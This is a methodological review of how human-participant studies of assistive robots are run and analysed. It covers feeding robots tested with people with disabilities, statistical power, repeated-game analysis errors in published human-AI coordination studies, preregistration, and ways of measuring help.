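The team took several safety precautions. Touching the tablet anywhere would stop the robot, so a person with poor aim could stop it in a hurry. The team made the arms weak at holding their position to reduce the force of a collision, and an experimenter kept a hand near a button that cut power to the motors. The robot also had software to detect signs of trouble, such as an unexpected noise, but the team made it less sensitive for this study to avoid false alarms. That was a reasonable choice with an experimenter standing by, but the study can't show how safe the robot would be without one.

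Participants also raised problems that the students' ratings had not revealed. Several felt overwhelmed or intimidated by the PR2's size at first, and one felt threatened when its thick arm came toward her. One participant with numb fingers had trouble with the touchscreen and wanted real buttons, while another had too little strength in her hands for buttons and preferred the touchscreen, so no single control suited both.

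Muscle spasms are another reason to include people with disabilities. They are common after a spinal cord injury and can jerk someone's head toward a fork at their lips. An able-bodied volunteer can move suddenly on request, but knows the movement is coming and can hold back. Even people who have spasms may not have one during a two-hour session. Researchers should record involuntary movements whenever they occur, and use a dummy to test the robot's response to sudden movements before it feeds anyone.

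The Georgia Tech team invited only people who could eat the chosen foods without difficulty. This was sensible for a first trial, but it excluded people with trouble swallowing, including some for whom a badly timed mouthful is most dangerous. A later Cornell project included a more varied group of 13 care recipients, a large number for this field. According to the Advanced Science News article *Using Machine Learning, Robotic Feeding System Empowers Users with Mobility Issues*, the team tested parts of its robot in two separate studies and then the whole system with these 13 people in a laboratory, a medical center and a home.

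### Meals on campus and at home

In a laboratory, researchers can keep everything about a meal the same except the part they are studying. Amal Nanavati, who led one of the projects that tested robots outside the laboratory, explains in the University of Washington's *Assistive Feeding Robot Gets Tested Outside the Lab* (2025) that this helps them test a single component but doesn't capture the variety of real meals.

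In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues first had six people with motor impairments eat a meal of their choice in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. One of the six was a *community researcher*, a team member with a disability who helps design and test the system. The robot, a Jaco arm with a fork, aborted a movement if the force on the fork exceeded 1 newton near the face (about the weight of a small apple), 50 newtons when pushing into food, or 4 newtons during any other movement. Each user also had a stop button, and the robot stopped by itself if it went half a second without a signal that all its safety equipment was working.

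The fork picked up the food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. Nanavati and colleagues compare this with the 80% that Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had found good enough for practical use in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020). Once the food was on the fork, the robot nearly always brought it to where the person could eat it. But a mouthful typically took from 1 to almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. This was partly because some participants controlled the robot by voice or with a joystick in the mouth and couldn't instruct it while chewing, a problem that an able-bodied volunteer using a tablet would not have had.

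Problems came up at every meal. Users solved 47 themselves, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for instance to move the plate or restart the software. One participant gave the system an A+ for usability and another gave it an F.

The second part of the project took place in one home. The team had planned it with Tyler Schrenk, a community researcher who had worked on the robot since 2021, but he died some months before it began. His friend Jonathan Ko, who also has quadriplegia, carried on the work and used the robot for ten meals over five days.

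Ko can't sit up on consecutive days, so he ate in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on two. His mouth joystick and laptop left the robot's arm so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle. Reflections on his forehead interfered with the face-detection software until a caregiver put a cap on his head. When the software still couldn't find his face reliably, Ko steered the arm himself, and he worked out a starting position that let him bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint. Without Ko steering, the robot completed at least 80% of its deliveries at six of the ten meals and at least 80% of its pick-ups at five.

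Ko set five goals for the week. He managed to eat while watching television, to have dinner with a caregiver, and to feed himself while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat while working, because he had to watch the robot and he types by dictation, which he can't do with a full mouth. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from depending on others at meals to needing only supervision.

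*FEAST*, another feeding system, can also give its user a drink and wipe their mouth, and users can change its behavior by typing or speaking a request. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested it with two community researchers, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. Each ate three meals at home, one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. The user and an experimenter each had an emergency stop. For a user who needed the food placed inside the mouth, the arm yielded to pressure, and the fork's holder had a weak point that would break under too much force, leaving only the tip behind.

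The robot picked up 106 of 122 bites and delivered 70 of 76. Although the two participants knew the system well, experimenters stepped in 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of a network fault and a damaged marker on the mug, and answered 20 questions. These totals are among the study's most useful results because they show how far the robot is from working in a home without an engineer in the room.

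### Company, caregivers and control

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) points out that a robot feeding someone at a shared table also has to fit in with the conversation and the behavior of the group. *WAFFLE* (2025) compared three ways of timing the next bite: with wearable sensors, at fixed intervals, or whenever the person opened their mouth. Fifteen participants ranked them without knowing which was which. Sensor-based timing got 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate with others. Waiting for an open mouth was the least popular, especially in company, because people also open their mouths to talk.

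One of the FEAST users solved the same problem at home by inventing a gesture, holding the mouth open for longer than people do when talking. The other set the robot to wait 100 seconds before moving on to the next bite, but then kept watching the countdown while trying to talk. This user's reported workload fell at the second meal and rose again at the social one. A single session would not have revealed the adjustment or its side effect.

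Home trials also involve caregivers, who have to live with the robot too. One of Ko's caregivers pointed out that they would need to choose foods that he liked and the robot could pick up. On busy mornings, they had no time to set it up and would rather feed him themselves. Ko thought that was fair, and didn't expect to use the robot if the setup took too long. During the study, though, the researchers set up the robot and cut up the food, which is much of the extra work the robot would create for a caregiver. A study that aims to show that a robot relieves caregivers should have them prepare the meal and set up the robot, and compare how long this takes them with how long they take to feed the person by hand.

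The strongest argument for these robots may be the control they give users. Ko and both FEAST users rated the robot above their caregivers for control over the meal and for independence. Ko said, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated." In a test of speed alone, the robot would have scored much worse than a caregiver, and the results would not have included what Ko valued.

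People disagree about what control means, however. Before building FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues talked to 21 care recipients, including the two community researchers. One disliked the idea of pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen, because they would no longer feel in control. Another wanted the robot to choose the next bite on social occasions so they could keep talking. A robot that asks for permission at every step would therefore suit the first person better than the second.

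### Can able-bodied volunteers stand in?

Able-bodied volunteers are easy to recruit, and they can leave their chair if something goes wrong. Testing with them is good enough for finding broken hardware and for comparing two policies that differ as much as the two in the dressing study. The dispute is about whether their ratings are evidence of how the people who would use the robot would rate it.

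The Georgia Tech team asked nine students and eight people with motor impairments about ease of use, comfort, success and safety, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. This is only weak evidence that students can stand in for people with impairments, because a difference of half a point would usually not reach significance in groups this small. The published p-values, all around .9, also don't fit the published averages. Students rated ease of use at 4.00 and people with impairments rated it at 4.75. With the standard deviations in the paper, the same test gives a p-value of about .09, which is not significant but is far from evidence that the groups agree.

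Able-bodied people may be harsher judges of these robots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied people with a range of mobility impairments and suggest that those with milder limitations expected more of the robot. For example, in the campus meals, the participant who gave the robot an F could sometimes feed himself with a technique of his own, and thought the robot would be more useful to people who couldn't, but another participant who sometimes fed herself gave it a B+. The Georgia Tech students neither agreed nor disagreed that the robot was fast enough, while the people with impairments were mostly satisfied with about the same speed.

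In other respects, able-bodied volunteers make a robot look better than it is, because they can reach the tablet, lean toward the fork and hold an arm in the air. Since the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct for them by adjusting every score by the same amount.

In some studies, volunteers judge a robot on behalf of others. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021), which covered feeding, shoe-fitting and jacket dressing, able-bodied users considered whether the robot would benefit people who depend on care. Their answers may suggest ideas, but they are guesses about someone else's life. Jenamani and colleagues made a better choice by bringing in an occupational therapist who had never used FEAST. The therapist invented ten realistic situations, adapted the robot to each and preferred the adapted version every time. The situations were probably well chosen,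 because an occupational therapist has seen many kinds of disability. The test shows that a newcomer with professional training can adjust the robot, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer with very limited movement can.

### What one to five users can establish

A study with a single intended user can prove that something is possible. Ko's ten meals showed that a person with quadriplegia could use this robot to eat ordinary food over a week, both in bed and in a wheelchair. One user can also prove that a problem exists, as Ko did with the reflections on his forehead, and researchers don't need a larger sample before fixing it.

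Small studies are much less reliable for finding problems that only some users have. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that a study with *n* randomly chosen users includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Share of users with the problem | 1 user | 2 users | 5 users | 13 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 83% | 99% |
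| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99% |

Five users will probably reveal the most common problems, but they are more likely than not to miss one that affects a tenth of users. The real chances of finding a problem are lower than the table shows, because the problem also has to occur during the study and because these users aren't a random sample. People who volunteer to have a robot in their home for a week tend to like technology and have enough space for the robot.

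For the same reason, trials with a handful of users can't establish that a robot is safe. If nobody gets hurt in 100 mouthfuls, the true rate of injury could still be as high as about 3 in 100, or roughly one injury per meal for someone who takes 30 mouthfuls. The case for safety has to rest mostly on force limits, breakaway forks and tests on dummies, and the trials with people are mainly a check for obvious oversights.

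These studies depend on community researchers, but their involvement makes the results harder to interpret. Ko and the two FEAST users helped design the systems, co-authored the papers that report their ratings, and had reasons to want the systems to succeed. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that such users may find the robot less demanding than others would, and Nanavati and colleagues want to repeat the home trial with other people for a similar reason. But a co-author with a disability is more likely than a paid stranger to tell the team bluntly what is wrong, and Ko's criticisms were detailed. Goodwill could also have influenced his ratings more easily than his successes and failures with the fork.

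The researchers' presence also affected how Ko used the robot. He said that without them he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. The study may therefore have underestimated how well the robot fits into a working day. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that long trials should eventually run without researchers present. That requires a robot that needs fewer interventions than FEAST, which averaged three per meal.

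*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that work at a table with a human partner, and the same person was the partner in all 20 trials of each condition. That person followed a fixed protocol, which makes the comparison between robots more precise. The 20 trials show how consistently the robots work with this partner, but results might differ with someone else, so the team ran further tests with different clothing and body shapes. Ko's ten meals have the same limitation, although he was free to do as he liked.

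A study with one user could still compare the robot with a caregiver for that user. For example, a computer could choose at random which of them feeds him at each of 20 dinners, and researchers could record the same ratings and timings after each meal. This would separate the effect of the robot from good and bad days, which ten meals with the robot alone can't do. The result would apply to him, which is enough if he is deciding whether to keep the robot.

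Researchers can hear from a wider range of people for less money by interviewing people who never use the robot. For their preparatory interviews, Jenamani and colleagues paid 19 care recipients around the United States $30 each to spend 90 minutes on a video call, where they watched recordings of the robot. These participants and the two community researchers came up with 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, and another, who breathes through a tube in the neck, needed to eat slowly. By the team's own count, FEAST can handle 36 of these types and the robot that Ko used can handle 17. Interviews can't show whether the robot would carry out a request well, but a team can use them to decide whom to recruit next. For example, if the first two home users both lean forward to eat, the team should look for a third who can't.

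## How many participants, and how to analyze repeated games

The main studies described so far had between 8 and 130 participants, except for the home trials of feeding robots, which had one or two users each.

| Study | People | Design | Games per person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | 8 | within | 16 | 2 robots with 2 policies each |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | within | 4 | alone and 3 assistants |
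| Puig and colleagues | 30 | within | 30 | alone and 2 robots |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | within | 32 | 4 agents |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | within | 6 | 6 agents |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | within | 35 | 7 agents |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | between | 5 | 3 agents, 1 per person |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | within | 6 | 6 agents |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | within | 20 | 5 agents |
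| Li and colleagues | 130 | within | 10 | 5 agents, 2 per person |

A "game" here can also be a Minecraft build, a household task or a 20-second trial in virtual reality. *PARTNR* is missing because its 129 participants split the tasks among themselves.

Carroll, Erickson, Li, Puig, Zhang and their respective colleagues all report how many people took part in their studies, but don't explain why they chose that number. This is normal in the field. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 papers from two robotics conferences held in 2019 and 2020, all with experiments on people. Only five reported a power analysis, the usual way to justify a sample size, and only three of those teams had done it before recruiting.

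### What power means

A study that compares two assistants can find a difference when there is none, or miss a real one. Researchers limit false findings by calling a result significant only if its p-value is below .05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistants were equally good. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing that difference.

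Power depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation between people. Suppose scores in an Overcooked game have a standard deviation of 40 points, and a new agent adds 20 points, the value of one soup. Its *effect size*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In a between-subjects study, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

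2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)²

A measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant in a two-sided test at 5%. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for four in five studies to reach that threshold. For a medium effect, the formula gives 63 people per group and an exact calculation gives 64, or 128 in all. Bartlett and colleagues use the same example and find that a study with 30 people per group would have about 47% power.

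In a within-subjects study, the 2 at the front of the formula disappears, and the exact answer for a medium effect is 34 people. The effect size is the average difference between each person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. This equals the between-subjects effect size if the correlation between people's scores with the two agents is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, because good players do well with both agents, about 15 people are enough to detect the same 20-point difference. If it is 0.2, the study needs about 53. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) is unusual in stating the correlation it assumed (0.5). Other teams should state theirs too, or estimate it from a pilot study.

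The calculation also works backwards, from the number of people to the smallest effect the study can reliably detect:

| People in the comparison | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Power for a medium effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8, within-subjects | 1.16 | 23% |
| 16, within-subjects | 0.75 | 46% |
| 20 per group, between-subjects | 0.91 | 34% |
| 32, within-subjects | 0.51 | 78% |
| 73, within-subjects | 0.33 | 99% |

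These figures assume one score per person in each condition. The first three rows match the studies by Erickson, Laidlaw and Carroll and their colleagues. With 20 people per group, an agent in the example above would have to add 36 points, almost two soups, to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The fourth row matches the study by Li and colleagues, which had 130 participants, but only about 32 compared the new agent with each of the four rivals. The study by Zhang and colleagues had fewer participants in total but more than twice as many per comparison.

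Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 20 people per group, the measured effect has to be at least 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result overstates it by 28% or more, and a team that plans its own study around the published figure will recruit too few people. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?* recommends taking the effect size from a similar study, or assuming a medium effect if none is available. It is safer to choose the smallest improvement worth having, such as one more soup per game, and recruit enough people to detect it.

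### Planned and typical sample sizes

Some recent studies in neighboring fields planned their sample sizes in advance. In *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a robot guide dog led blindfolded people. The researchers calculated that they needed 12 participants to detect a large effect, then added 25%, for a total of 15, because they planned to use rank-based tests, which they expected to be less powerful. Because the paper explains this calculation, readers can see that the study could easily have missed a medium effect.

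*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods meant to help language models understand what users are thinking. The researchers calculated that they needed 37 people for one group and 30 for the other, and recruited 50 for each. Participants showed no strong or consistent preference between the methods. With this many people, the result is reasonable evidence that any differences are subtle.

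Detecting a large effect takes few people, even in a between-subjects study. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) estimates that 22 people would give 95% power to detect a difference between a robot that uses words and body language to ask for help and one that uses neither.

Sample-size formulas work less well when people play several games in several kitchens. Researchers can instead simulate a thousand studies, analyze each one as they plan to analyze the real one, and count how often they detect the effect. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used 1,000 simulated samples and found that an experiment with 25 participants would support its main hypothesis only 41% of the time. The researchers ran the simulation after their experiments, when it could only explain why the results were uncertain. Simulations are much more useful before recruiting, when researchers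 can still add participants.

Reviews suggest that many human-robot interaction studies have too few participants. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, collected recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Four of these reported median sample sizes, which were 21, 22, 29 and 37 people. Most of the effects were small to moderate, so studies of this size would often miss them. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) found a higher average of 44.7 people among the studies it reviewed, but a few large studies can raise an average.

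Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted a result it had obtained with 42 people and repeated the study three times, with 140, 200 and 396 people. Most of the original findings did not appear in any of the three repeats. Few researchers have tried to repeat studies of this kind, so this one case doesn't show how often such findings fail to replicate.

A small sample can still be the right choice when the intended users are hard to find, as they are for feeding robots. Bartlett and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to report the statistical power they achieved and word their conclusions to match. They also point out that it is an ethical problem to take up vulnerable people's time with a study too small to answer its question. An ethics committee can judge this better if it sees the power calculation.

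### Why five games by one person are not five people

Having each person play more games helps, but five games from one person don't give five times as much information as one game. Someone who is good at Overcooked will probably score well in all five, so the games after the first one or two add little information about how other people would do.

The *design effect* measures how much this matters in a between-subjects study:

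design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

Here *m* is the number of games per person, and the correlation is how similar two games by the same person are, compared with games by different people. Dividing the total number of games by the design effect gives the number of independent games, each by a different person, that would be equally informative. For 60 people with five games each:

| Correlation | Design effect | 300 games are worth |
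|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 independent games |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60 |

If the correlation between games played by the same person is 0.5, having 60 participants play five games each instead of one raises the effective sample size from 60 to 100. No number of games per person could raise it above 120. Several games per person can still be sensible, because another game takes only a minute, while each new participant has to complete the consent form and the tutorial.

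Treating the 300 games as independent ignores the correlation between games played by the same person. If that correlation is 0.5, the true standard error is 1.7 times the calculated one, so many chance differences will look significant. Statisticians call this a *unit-of-analysis* error because the researchers assigned people to agents but analyzed games.

### Three published tests

Carroll and colleagues report F(2,224) = 6.49 for the difference between their three agents. The first number in brackets is the number of agents minus one. The second is roughly the number of independent data points minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. If they had averaged each person's games, they would have had 60 data points in three groups, and the second number would have been 57. A value of 224 means that they treated each game as a separate data point. Their analysis adjusted for "player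 index", but a separate term for each participant would have reduced the second number to about 200, so "player index" probably refers to which of the two chefs the person controlled.

Each person met only one agent, so this error makes the p-value too small. The size of the effect depends on the correlation between games played by the same person, which the paper doesn't report. The published F corresponds to p = .002. About 4.3 games per person remained after exclusions, and a rough correction divides F by the design effect and uses 57 denominator degrees of freedom instead of 224. The corrected p-value is about .01 if the correlation is 0.1, just under .05 if it is 0.3, and about .10 if it is 0.5. The correlation may be low, because the five kitchens demand different skills and the analysis already removed differences between kitchens. The finding is probably right, and a result from Strouse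 and colleagues supports it, but the evidence from the original 60 people is weaker than the published p-value implies.

The virtual-reality study by Erickson and colleagues is easier to check. They compared ratings of the original and retrained robots with a *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If the policies were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Eight people have 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible patterns of pluses and minuses. In two of these, all eight people prefer the same policy, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/256, or .0078. The published p-values are below .001, which requires at least 11 pairs, so the researchers must have counted trials, probably 64 pairs from eight people.

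Someone who prefers the retrained robot for drinking may well prefer it for scratching too, so the 64 differences aren't independent, and the p-values are probably too small. But if all eight people gave the retrained policies a higher average rating, the correct p-value would be .0078, which is still significant, though it wouldn't support the claim of p < .001.

Erickson and colleagues' comparison of body sizes has no such defense. They report p < .001 for the difference in torso height between the participants and the simulated patients used in the original training. But a person's torso height doesn't change between the first trial and the sixteenth, so the correlation between repeated measurements of the same person is practically 1, and the repeats add nothing to the eight participants' heights. Erickson and colleagues also take a p-value of .29 as a sign that the new simulated patients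 match real people better, but a non-significant result from eight people is weak evidence of a match. The participants' torsos measured 51 to 58 cm, while the new simulated ones ranged from 44 to 70 cm. This wide range may be good for training, but the test doesn't show that the two groups have the same distribution of heights.

Zhang and colleagues had each person play one game with each agent, so they had no repeated games to pool within a condition. They used a paired test for the ratings but compared the scores with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people and so counts differences in skill between players as noise. With a standard deviation of 40 points, 73 players and a correlation of 0.5 between a player's two scores, Welch's test gives a standard error of 6.6 points, while a paired test gives 4.7.

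This error usually makes a p-value too large, so the researchers could fairly say that their agent did better even on a stricter test. The error would make it too small if people who did well with one agent tended to do badly with the other, but this is unlikely when all the agents play the same cooking game.

The test does not account for a second problem, which works in the opposite direction. Only about nine people played with each of a method's eight training runs, and if one run happens to be good, all nine will tend to score well with it. The design effect applies here too, with games grouped by training run instead of by person. If scores within a run have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.8, and the 73 games with each method carry about as much information as 40 independent games. It is hard to tell which of the two errors is larger without the individual scores.

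### An analysis that keeps people, kitchens and training runs apart

The simplest solution is to average each person's games in each condition and run a paired test on the averages. This works well if everyone played the same number of games in the same kitchens. It would have been enough for the virtual reality study with eight people.

A *mixed-effects model* is more flexible. It splits each score into parts:

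score = average for this agent + person + kitchen + training run + chance

The model estimates how much people differ and accounts for this when comparing the agents. It can also handle missing games and unequal numbers of tasks. Person and training run are usually *random effects*, meaning the model treats them as a sample from a larger population of people and runs. Two or five kitchens are too few to estimate how much kitchens vary in general, so it is better to give each kitchen its own fixed average and limit the conclusions to those kitchens.

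Puig and colleagues give a worked example with the 900 tasks in their simulated homes. Their models gave each person and each home its own baseline, called a *random intercept*, so that a slow participant or a large house didn't make a robot look worse. They used a Poisson model for the number of steps, because steps are counts, and a logistic model for whether a collision happened. They then compared the three conditions in pairs. They used lme4, a free package for the statistics program R.

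A team that copies this analysis should add a *random slope*, a term for how much each person gains from each robot. The baselines account for people who are slow in every condition, but not for a robot that helps some people more than others. If the benefit does vary between people and the model lacks this term, ten tasks per condition will make the average benefit look more certain than it is.

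The Poisson model also allows for too little variation. After accounting for the person and the home, it assumes that a task averaging 1,000 steps will typically vary by only about 32, the square root of 1,000. Real tasks vary far more because some objects are in the next room and others are at the far end of the house. Under the Poisson assumption, the 78-step difference between the two robots would have been highly significant. The published p-value is .053, so the researchers probably allowed for extra variation in a way the paper doesn't describe. A team can do this with a negative binomial model, which estimates the extra variation from the data.

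### How much the training run matters

Whether the statistical model should include training runs depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether its robot helps people has only one trained network to test, so other runs don't matter. Researchers who claim that their training method is better than another are also making a claim about agents that haven't been trained yet, so their model should account for variation between runs.

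Training the same robot again can produce very different results. Puig and colleagues trained their single-partner robot three times and tested each version with ten simulated partners. With many of the partners, the average success rate was close to one third or two thirds, because only one or two of the three versions had learned to fetch the object that the partner left alone. So any single version could have looked excellent or useless with a given partner. Puig and colleagues don't say how many of the three versions they used with their 30 participants.

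Adding more participants doesn't make up for having few training runs. The eight runs per method in the study by Zhang and colleagues are like eight participants per group in a between-subjects study. Even if thousands of people played with the agent from each run, the difference between two methods would have to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs for an 80% chance of detecting it. With one run per method, no analysis can tell whether one method is better or just had a lucky run. A team on a small budget could first test many runs with a proxy partner to see how much they vary. If they hardly differ, two or three may be enough for the study with people, although runs that perform equally well with a proxy can still differ with people.

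### Many comparisons, and intervals

Each extra test adds another chance of a false finding. Five independent tests at the 5% level, in an example from Leichtmann and colleagues, have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is nothing to find. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, such as .05 divided by the number of tests, which is .01 for five tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but is less strict. It requires the smallest of the five p-values to be at most .01, the next at most .0125, and so on up to .05. Carroll and colleagues used another standard correction, Tukey's, when they compared their agents in pairs.

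Zhang and colleagues don't mention a correction for multiple comparisons. They hardly need one for the scores, because they claim that their agent beats all five rivals, and this claim would be entirely wrong only if all five results were due to chance. A correction matters more for the questionnaire. Seven statements and five rivals make 35 possible comparisons, and one or two would be significant by chance even if participants liked all the agents equally. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by choosing one or two main questions before the study and describing the rest as exploratory.

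Researchers should also publish a *confidence interval* for each difference, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The difference between the two household robots was "not significant" (p = .053), which could give the impression that they were equally fast. If that p-value is uncorrected, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 158 steps, so the single-partner robot may save anywhere from no time to about 15% of the task.

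An interval can also make a negative result useful, because readers can judge whether the effects it leaves possible are large enough to matter. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested whether people in a group game cooperate differently when a partner is labeled "AI". The researchers found almost no difference, and their 90% interval ruled out effects larger than about 4 tokens, the game's currency.

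### Writing the plan down first

Researchers analyzing repeated games can count people or games, drop some participants, add or remove a kitchen, and pick one question out of seven. Even honest researchers are more likely to keep looking for mistakes when the result disappoints them. *Preregistration* limits these choices. Before collecting data, the team files a dated plan on a public website, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

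Researchers can change a preregistered plan. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* preregistered a plan to calculate its sample size from a pilot study, but the pilot effect was close to zero, so the calculation would have called for an unrealistic number of people. The researchers instead aimed for enough data to detect a difference that would matter in practice, and ended up with 236 group games. The paper explains the change, so readers can judge it for themselves.

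Exclusion rules belong in the plan too. Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and removed 18 whose questionnaires were incomplete or had problems such as zero points for everything. The rule is sensible, since someone who gives every agent zero was probably clicking through without reading. But because it depends on the answers, it could also remove a participant who disliked both agents.

The analysis plan for an Overcooked study needs only a page or two. It should name the main score, the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of people and training runs, the exclusion rules and the most important comparisons. It should also include the analysis code, which the team can test on simulated data while calculating statistical power. This test makes mistakes easy to spot. For example, if the code counts games as people, its output will show 300 participants when the team simulated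 only 60.

Conferences could ask for much of this information when researchers submit a paper. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025) proposes a standard form for describing studies. Nine researchers reviewed it and thought it would be valuable, though they wanted more room for qualitative work such as interviews. Submission is too late to fix a study with too few participants, but researchers who expect to fill in the form may work out earlier how many they need.

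## Measuring help by performance and by opinion

The main score in an analysis plan can measure performance, such as how long a team takes to finish a task, or opinion, such as how much people liked the assistant. These measures can lead to different conclusions, and so can two measures of performance. Researchers who look at several results before choosing the main score can usually find one that favors their assistant.

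### One chore, five kinds of measure

Suppose a woman has to put away 12 objects in a simulated home. Alone, she takes 10 minutes and performs 24 actions, picking up and putting down each object. She then does an equally hard task with a robot, which takes them 12.5 minutes. The robot puts away three of the objects, but it bumps into her twice. It also takes a book she has already shelved and carries it back to the table, so she has to shelve it again. She performs 20 actions, 18 for her own nine objects and two to reshelve the book.

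| What the measure counts | Alone | With the robot | How the robot looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's result: objects put away in the end | 12 | 12 | no help |
| Team's result: objects put away after 10 minutes | 12 | 10 | harmful |
| Person's effort: her own actions | 24 | 20 | helpful |
| Person's time: minutes until the job is done | 10 | 12.5 | harmful |
| Assistant's share of the work | none | 25% | helpful |
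| Harm: collisions | 0 | 2 | harmful |
| Harm: finished work undone | 0 | 1 | harmful |

The measures used in the Minecraft and simulated-home studies give a normalized action count of 0.83, a relative efficiency of 80% and task offloading of 25%. All three are correct, and a company could truthfully advertise that its robot does a quarter of the housework.

Overcooked studies usually measure help by the team's result. This suits jobs that neither player can do alone, but the result depends on the person's skill as well as the assistant's, and it doesn't show who did the work. It also can't distinguish between assistants once every team reaches the maximum, as in the first row of the table.

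Counting the person's actions leaves out the effort of working out what the robot will do next, which may be the most tiring part for people who can bend and carry easily.

Time can be an ambiguous measure of help, because a robot may deal with the last few objects after its owner has left the room. A study should record both when she is free and when the job is done.

The assistant's share is the easiest of these measures to misuse. It can't fall below zero, so a robot that only gets in the way scores the same as one that does nothing. A robot can also raise its share by taking the easy objects before the person reaches them.

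Harm should be reported separately from the score. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang and colleagues divided the number of collisions by the number of deliveries. This makes sense if a busy team is bound to collide more often, but it also penalizes a low-scoring agent twice. Suppose two agents each collide with the person six times in a game, but one team delivers six dishes and the other delivers three. The first agent has one collision per dish and the second has two. Reporting collisions per minute next to the score would distinguish colliding often from delivering few dishes.

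### Ways of asking people

The quickest way to collect an opinion is to ask for a single rating. Kang and colleagues asked people to rate coordination once after each one-minute game. People will tolerate little more than that 35 times in a row. But a slip or misreading can distort a single rating, and two people may understand "coordination" differently.

A multi-item scale reduces this noise by averaging several related statements. If *k* statements have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of their average is roughly

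*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to chance. If the correlation between statements is 0.5, one statement has a reliability of 0.50, three have 0.75 and nine have 0.90, so the first few extra statements improve reliability most.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two scales for people to rate their cooperation with an AI. One started with 15 statements about how cooperative the AI was, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The other has nine statements about the team as a whole, the AI's contribution and the person's own. The researchers tested the scales on 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based program and a learned one. Both scales distinguished better partners from worse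 ones. Both also have a version for human partners, so researchers can use nearly the same questions to get a baseline for comparison.

Attig and colleagues asked the Hanabi players how confident they felt about answering each statement, which is an easy way to find questions that people can't really answer. They also had a bilingual speaker translate the English version back into German without seeing the original, which exposed seven mismatches. Other teams could copy both steps. However, I would not tell participants whether their partner had been a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaire, as this study did. Withholding this until the games were over kept prejudice from affecting play, but someone who has just learned that a partner was a machine may rate it lower for that reason alone.

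Researchers can also ask people to choose between their last two partners, as Strouse and colleagues did, but people can prefer one of two assistants even when both are useless. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) addressed this in the last of the three studies in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Each of 301 people played one game with an agent, then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. The option to play alone gives a baseline for opinions, like the solo baseline for performance. People earned money for every point, so choosing a bad partner out of politeness could lower their earnings.

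A single question asking participants to rank four agents gives six comparisons between pairs, although it doesn't show how large the gaps are. Ranking also relies on memory, and after half an hour with six agents, participants are probably guessing the middle places. Giving each agent a color helps participants remember them. In their studies with several agents, McKee and colleagues chose the colors at random for each participant and kept them for the whole session, so no agent benefited from having a popular color.

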